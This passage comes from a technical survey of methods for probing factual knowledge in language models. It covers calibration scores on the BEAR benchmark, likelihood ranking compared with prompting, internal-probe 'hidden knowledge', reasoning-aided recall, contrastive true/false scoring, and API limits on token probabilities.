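$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both ACE and the Brier score. Unlike ACE, the Brier score also rewards a model for being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

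Kissling and colleagues also combined five templates. They averaged the chosen answer's share across all five, counting it as zero in any template where that answer didn't rank first. The table shows the ACE for each measure.

| Model | Largest share | Margin | Average over five templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.207 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
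| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.144 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.400 | 0.254 | 0.116 |

All six models are overconfident when confidence is measured by the largest share. Averaging over the templates gave the lowest Brier score for every model in the paper's main results, and usually a lower ACE than the margin did. This makes sense because an answer that changes with the wording is less likely to be something the model knows.

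Part of the improvement may come from how the method picks the answer. When the templates disagree, it keeps the answer with the lowest share. Suppose four templates give Kampala, the right answer, with a share of 0.65, and the fifth gives Nairobi with 0.40. The method chooses Nairobi, with a confidence of 0.40 divided by five, or 0.08. This answer is wrong, but its low confidence adds only 0.006 to the Brier total. Choosing Kampala would give a confidence of 0.52 and add 0.23. The rule therefore improves calibration partly by replacing answers the model usually gets right with wrong ones it barely supports. The accuracies the paper reports are averages over the templates, so they don't show how much the rule lowers accuracy.

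Larger models were usually better calibrated, mainly because they were right more often. A model that is always very confident becomes better calibrated simply by making fewer mistakes. Kissling and colleagues find this worrying because it suggests the models have not become much better at recognising their own errors.

### Why masked models look overconfident

To separate calibration from accuracy, the researchers paired causal and masked models that scored about the same on BEAR. Each cell in the table gives the causal model's figure first.

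| Causal and masked model | Accuracy (%) | Brier, margin | Brier, five templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M, RoBERTa-base | 15.6, 16.0 | 0.186, 0.291 | 0.130, 0.162 |
| GPT-2 medium, BERT-base | 18.4, 18.1 | 0.179, 0.276 | 0.110, 0.205 |
| GPT-2 large, RoBERTa-large | 21.5, 21.1 | 0.163, 0.278 | 0.116, 0.158 |
| OPT-350M, BERT-large | 19.0, 19.3 | 0.177, 0.285 | 0.127, 0.196 |
| Gemma 3 270M, ModernBERT-base | 15.5, 16.8 | 0.224, 0.289 | 0.116, 0.152 |
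| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ModernBERT-large | 21.6, 22.0 | 0.182, 0.262 | 0.115, 0.148 |

The masked model did worse in every pair. The gap ranges from 0.065 to 0.115 with the margin and from 0.032 to 0.095 with five templates.

The causal models' scores are not good either. A model that is right 22% of the time could get a Brier score of about 0.17 by always reporting a confidence of 0.22. Qwen3.5-0.8B's 0.182 is slightly worse than that, and ModernBERT-large's 0.262 is much worse.

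Kissling and colleagues argue that the gap arises mainly because masked models lack a proper sentence-level likelihood. Each share computed from a causal model's scores is the conditional probability of a statement, given that the text is one of the candidates. Shares computed from PLLs do not have this meaning, so there is no reason to expect them to match accuracy.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Causal models have a proper likelihood and are still overconfident. For example, OPT-125M has an ACE of 0.299 by its largest share. Because BEAR's answers are balanced, even accurate text probabilities can be badly calibrated on it. The lack of a proper likelihood also doesn't explain why the models err towards overconfidence. The PLL's double counting of the link between subject and answer would explain this.

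Dividing the PLLs by two before the softmax would test that idea. The order of the candidates, and so the accuracy, would stay the same. If most of the gap between the two kinds of model disappeared, the cause would be the scale of the scores, not what masked models have learned. Another test would use only one-token answers and score only that token. A masked model gives a proper probability for it, so any remaining overconfidence could not come from the PLL. Neither test would correct for the differences in size and training text between the models in each pair.

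### The number of candidates

Calibration also depends on how many wrong answers the tester offers. For BEAR's one-to-one relations, Kissling and colleagues repeated the test with random subsets of the 60 candidates. In causal models with fewer than a billion parameters, adding candidates lowered confidence faster than accuracy, so the ACE fell. The effect was weaker in larger causal models and in masked ones, where the ACE levelled off after 15 to 20 candidates. For BERT-base and Qwen3.5-4B, the ACE rose at first because accuracy fell faster than confidence.

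Errors were much larger on FACTOR, which has only four options per question. Ten causal models had an average ACE of 0.475 on it, compared with 0.213 for causal models on BEAR. Most of this difference seems to come from the number of options. With five candidates per question on BEAR, GPT-2 large got 49.0% right with an ACE of 0.33, and OPT-6.7B had nearly the same results on FACTOR (49.3% and 0.323).

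On FACTOR, the margin improved ACE for the ten models in that average but worsened it for all six of the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models. For Qwen3.5-9B, ACE rose from 0.284 to 0.544.

Calibration error therefore tends to be lower when there are more candidates. But a low error can just mean that low confidence matches low accuracy, as it can with scores averaged over tokens.

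## Likelihood ranking compared with asking the model

BEAR suits models that continue text, but most people now ask questions of models trained further to follow instructions. Some of these models do surprisingly badly on BEAR. Gemma 3 12B, for example, did worse than the older and smaller Gemma 7B. Comparing statement scores with answers to questions can help show whether such models know fewer facts or just give different probabilities to plain statements.

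### Reading probabilities or asking about them

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of finding out what a model has learned about language. One is to directly read the probabilities the model assigns to two alternatives. For example, a model should give "arrow" a higher probability than "interview" after "The archer released the". The other is to show the model the same beginning and ask which of the two words is more likely to come next.

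The study used three wordings of the question on six models: three sizes of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The models had four tasks: predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words (395 pairs), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. The last two tasks each used 735 pairs of sentences.

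Measuring the model's probabilities directly did best in nearly every case. One exception was a small test in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 chose the better sentence about 60% of the time by probability and 80% when asked. Prompts worked better when they showed both sentences instead of one. The less a prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements.

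Even in the prompted tests, the models did not have to write anything. Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of the permitted replies, such as "Yes" and "No", so refusals and badly formatted answers can't explain the poor results. They concluded that a model can fail a prompted test of something it has learned. However, two of the four tasks concern grammar, and a third concerns the plausibility of events. The fourth, predicting the last word of sentences such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings", is the closest to a factual test, but it had no wrong answers to rank.

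Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested something closer to world knowledge. They compared the summed log-probabilities that base and instruction-tuned versions of three open seven-billion-parameter models gave to plausible and implausible sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the base version first, where guessing would score 50%.

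| Implausible sentence | People | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher") | 100 | 95, 93 | 97, 94 | 93, 93 |
| Unusual object ("The actor won the battle") | 99 | 91, 93 | 92, 91 | 93, 93 |
| Unlikely roles ("The boy tutored the nanny") | 95 | 82, 73 | 79, 74 | 71, 71 |

Instruction tuning changed most of these scores by three points or less, but on the hardest test it lowered Mistral's score by nine points and Falcon's by five. A similar effect could have lowered the BEAR scores of tuned models, though probably not by enough to explain all the surprising results.

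When Kauf and colleagues asked the models about plausibility instead, Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the four prompts. Mistral's results depended on the prompt. On the hardest test, the tuned version got 84% right when asked which of two sentences was more plausible, 11 points higher than its score from log-probabilities. When asked about one sentence at a time, it got 50%, which is chance. Using only the log-probabilities or only the second prompt would therefore have underestimated what this model knew.

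Another of their experiments shows that scoring a whole statement can be less reliable than scoring only the answer. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd by itself but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". The researchers tested whether such sentences were more probable after a helpful context like this one than after an unhelpful one, here about a cute child. The probability of the key word alone, here "beak", was higher after the helpful context for 90% to 99% of the items, depending on the model, but the probability of the whole sentence was higher for only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" was in the text, the models could predict the yellow tail more easily, even in the unhelpful context. Text after an answer can therefore weaken the evidence, which is another reason to put the answer last in a template.

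### Different trends with model size

The models in those two studies were small by current standards. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) compared statement scoring with prompting on 95 open causal models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. They took 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets and used another model, gpt-oss-20b, to turn every option into a statement. In a check of about 1% of the questions, two other language models rated 99% of the statements as keeping the original meaning. In 95% of the questions, all the statements had the same sentence pattern.

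For the statement test, the researchers gave each model one statement at a time, without the question, and took the statement with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. The lowest perplexity is equivalent to the highest mean log-probability per token. For the prompted test, they showed the model the question with its lettered options and asked for only the letter.

Accuracy from likelihood ranking rose slowly with model size and changed little with instruction tuning. Accuracy from prompting rose steeply, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Small models often did much worse when prompted than under likelihood ranking, and large models did much better. Prompting overtook likelihood ranking at a smaller size for instruction-tuned models than for base models.

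Bondielli and colleagues suggest this happens because instruction tuning teaches a model to turn weak preferences into a definite choice but leaves the preferences largely unchanged. They point out that the perplexities of a model's first and second choices were usually almost equal.

In a control on 51 of the models, they also showed the question with all its options and then scored each option by its likelihood. These scores rose with model size at about the same rate as prompted accuracy ($p = 0.58$ for the difference in slopes). So the flat trend appears when the tester removes the question and the list of options, and is not due to the use of likelihoods itself. A prompted model can use the question and the list to compare the answers and rule some out.

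Their scoring rule may have made the preferences look weaker than they were. Suppose a true and a false statement have 20 tokens each, and the model assigns the true one eight times the probability of the false one. The sums of their log-probabilities differ by 2.08, but the means differ by only 0.10. If the true statement has a perplexity of 10, the false one has a perplexity of 11.1, which looks like a near tie. Using the mean can also change the ranking when the statements differ in length, and it tended to reduce accuracy on BEAR.

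The choice of questions also affects the comparison. Two of the ten datasets, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, require substantial reasoning. Another, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common false claims, so a false statement may well be the more probable text. Earlier tests with GPT-3 showed that the wrong options in OpenBookQA tend to sound more natural than the right one, and the plain mean does not correct for this. Consistent with this, the crossing point came at a smaller model size on OpenBookQA than on SciQ, a science test on which statement scoring got 65% to 85% right.

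BEAR shows a clearer improvement with size. In the 2024 tests, OPT gained about 16 points between 1.3 and 30 billion parameters, and Gemma gained about 12 between 2 and 7 billion. BEAR uses sums, and its questions ask for simple facts about named things. The new results are therefore a good reason not to use statement scoring as a general measure of ability, but weaker evidence that it fails to measure factual recall. Asking the same models BEAR's questions in both formats would test this more directly.

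### Answers that a model ranks highly but doesn't give

Ranking answers and asking the model can give different results even on simple facts. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the correct one scored higher. The questions ask who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Such questions have so many possible answers that lucky guesses are rare. The candidates were the answers the model gave in 1,000 attempts at each question, plus the reference answer, which the attempts did not include for 64% of the questions.

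They compared three scores based on output probabilities with a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The first score is the probability of the answer given the question, and the second corrects that probability for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer and measured the probability that it would reply "True". The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

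| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-corrected | "True" | Internal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
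| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW" when asked the question, but the internal score ranks both correct answers first. The "True" score does better than the other two output scores in this example, as it did for all three models on all four relations, so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing one.

The next table shows how often each way of choosing an answer was right, averaged over the three models.

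| Choice of answer | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2 |
| Most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers | 22.3 |
| Highest internal score among the sampled answers | 23.7 |
| Highest internal score, with the reference answer added | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3 |

Using the internal score to choose among answers the model produced helps only a little, but it helps much more when the tester supplies the correct answer. A ranking test such as BEAR always supplies the correct answer, so a model can get credit for facts it would rarely or never give as an answer.

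Gekhman and colleagues scored only answers to questions, so we can't tell from their study how statement scoring compares with the internal score. They discuss ranking complete statements as an alternative and note that the statements would have to share a fixed template. They call knowledge "hidden" if no output-based score reveals it, but they could try only three such scores, and another might narrow the gap with the internal score.

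It is also unclear what the internal classifier measures. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such classifiers detect which answer the model favours, which is often the correct one. They trained two classifiers to recognise correct answers, one on pairs in which the model gave the correct answer the higher probability and the other on pairs in which it favoured the wrong answer. On new questions, the first did better than a ranking by mean log-probability and the second did worse, in all twelve comparisons. On two of their three tests, even a classifier trained only on wrong answers, to pick the one the model favoured, was better than the same ranking at choosing correct answers.

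The classifier in *Inside-Out* learned from pairs in which the correct example was the answer the model gave by default, so it could have learned to prefer probable answers. But that preference doesn't easily explain one of the results. In 7.2% of the questions, the correct answer had a probability below 1% and no correct answer appeared in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked all the correct answers above all the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues mostly measured the model's preferences among listed options, which can differ from its probability of producing each answer without a list. The classifier may have detected that kind of preference, which would make the hidden knowledge closer to recognition than to recall.

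### Recall with and without reasoning

Outside researchers can't access the activations of private models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, relied on written answers. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, usually about 100 words. They counted it as "known" if the model could also answer four questions without that text, two asking for the object and two for the subject.

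GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. The models were worse at naming the subject than the object, but equally good at choosing either from a list. This is consistent with the gap that *Inside-Out* found between checking answers and producing them.

Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of the facts would count as encoded and 66% as known, even though every test was equally hard. In practice, results on the same fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller, but the gap still can't be attributed entirely to forgetting.

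Letting the models reason before they answered recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps even with questions that have no steps to work through, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. For all three models they tested, reasoning raised the chance of getting at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts, and it nearly doubled that chance for Qwen3-32B on one test. The gains were no larger on questions that needed several steps.

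Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions about named entities. Real reasoning helped more, because the models recalled related facts that led to the answer. When the researchers gave the model only a list of those facts, with reasoning switched off, they recovered most of the benefit. But reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

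In ordinary statement scoring, the model reads each statement once and writes nothing first, so it can't generate filler text or recall related facts beforehand. A tester could place the same filler text or recalled facts before every candidate statement. The score would then measure what the model can work out with help from text it wrote earlier, which is closer to how people use it but further from what it recalls directly.

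### Scoring a claim against a false version of its context

Likelihoods also depend on how common a statement's words are, whether or not the statement is true. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to cancel this effect by scoring the same claim twice. They place it after a prompt such as "The following statement is factually true:" and then after "The following statement is factually false:". For a claim $y$ with $L$ tokens, the score is

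$$E(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid \text{true prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{false prompt})}{L}$$

averaged over five pairs of prompts. If true and false claims are equally common, Bayes' rule turns an exact log-likelihood difference into a probability that the claim is true, through the function $1/(1+e^{-E})$. The researchers apply this function to the average per token, so their result only approximates that probability.

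Here is an example with made-up log-likelihoods and one pair of prompts. Each word and full stop counts as one token.

| Claim | After "true" | After "false" | Difference | $E$ | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of Brunei is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −12.6 | −14.4 | +1.8 | +0.20 | 0.55 |
| The capital of Uganda is Nairobi. | −8.4 | −7.7 | −0.7 | −0.10 | 0.48 |

The false claim about Uganda has a higher raw likelihood than the true one about Brunei, whether the tester sums or averages the token scores. The contrastive score reverses the order because it subtracts a second likelihood, and the rare names lower both of Brunei's likelihoods by about the same amount. PMI also subtracts a second likelihood, but it computes that likelihood with a neutral prompt and usually compares answers to one question. The contrastive score can be applied to a single claim, without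 a list of candidates.

Srey and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in base and tuned versions, on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They compared their score with raw likelihood and with the probability of "True" relative to "False" when the model was asked whether the statement was true. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

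| Score | English | All languages | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw likelihood | 0.725 | 0.644 | – | – | – |
| Asking "true or false" | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.550 |
| Contrastive score | 0.778 | 0.689 | 0.736 | 0.678 | 0.652 |

The contrast improved on raw likelihood by about five points, both in English and on average. Most of the gain came from the subtraction, since the likelihood after the "true" prompt alone reached only 0.631. Dividing by length made almost no difference.

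Asking the model did better than the contrastive score in plain text. When the researchers used the chat format that tuned models normally receive, asking fell close to chance, and the contrastive score fell by less. Anyone who scores a tuned model should therefore report whether they used its chat format, since this can change the result by more than the choice between the two methods.

The confidences in the example are close to 0.5, and so were the real ones. The Brier score for the contrastive method averaged 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. The method also depends on the word "false" affecting the model's output. A model that ignored the word, as BERT tended to ignore "not", would give every claim a score near zero.

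The five-point gain may not carry over to BEAR. The test pooled claims about different subjects, some with much rarer names than others. In BEAR, the candidate statements for a question share their subject and template, so much of what the contrast removes is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect their ranking. The contrast could still help when the answers differ in how common they are.

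### What each method can show

| | Statement ranking | Multiple-choice question | Open question | Contrastive score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording that matters | Template, form of the answer | Question, options, reply format | Question | Claim, "true" and "false" prompts |
| Refusals | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Chance of a lucky guess | One in the number of candidates | One in the number of options | Small if many answers are possible | Half, for a balanced true-or-false test |
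| Reasoning first | Not in the usual form | Yes | Yes | Not in the usual form |
| What the tester needs | Probability of every token in a given text | The reply | The reply and a way to grade it | Probability of every token in a given text |

A low prompted score can reflect poor formatting, which is one more reason why small models may do better on statements. Bondielli and colleagues noticed that a single space at the end of their prompt made several base models stop without answering, while tuned models still answered. Their program also counted a reply as wrong if it contained more than one option.

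Testers who ask a model questions must decide how to count refusals. Calderon and colleagues left them out, scoring each question as the number of correct replies divided by the total of correct and incorrect ones. With two correct replies, one wrong one and five refusals, a model gets 67% and passes, though it answered correctly only a quarter of the time. This hardly affected their results, because replies they could not grade as right or wrong made up less than 5% of the total. It would matter more for a model that often declines to answer. Ranking statements avoids the problem, but it can't show whether a model would admit that it doesn't know.

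Lucky guesses are easier to allow for in a ranking test, because the number of candidates gives the chance level. Guessing is harder with open questions but still possible. For example, a model that doesn't know which country a town is in can still name a likely one. *Inside-Out* therefore left out questions about countries, professions and languages.

### Access to token probabilities

Statement ranking and contrastive scores both need token probabilities, and companies that sell access to private models decide which probabilities users can see. Hu and Levy reported that in 2023 OpenAI stopped giving users the GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct probabilities that these methods need. OpenAI's chat models at the time provided no token probabilities.

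*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that by June 2025, ChatGPT's programming interface returned probabilities for no more than the five most likely next tokens, and Gemini's returned none. Companies change these limits, so testers have to check the documentation for the model they want to use.

The probabilities of the five most likely next tokens are enough to compare "True" with "False" or one option letter with another, but they are rarely enough to score a statement. After "The capital of Brunei is", the token "Bandar" might be only the tenth most likely, so the tester would have no probability for it. Most of the wrong candidates in a list of 60 would be missing too.

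Researchers can roughly estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and measuring the share of replies that contain it. But an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 replies, so this method can't rank two answers that the model almost never gives. With a private model, researchers can use only written answers and choices from a list. They can still score full statements with open models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.
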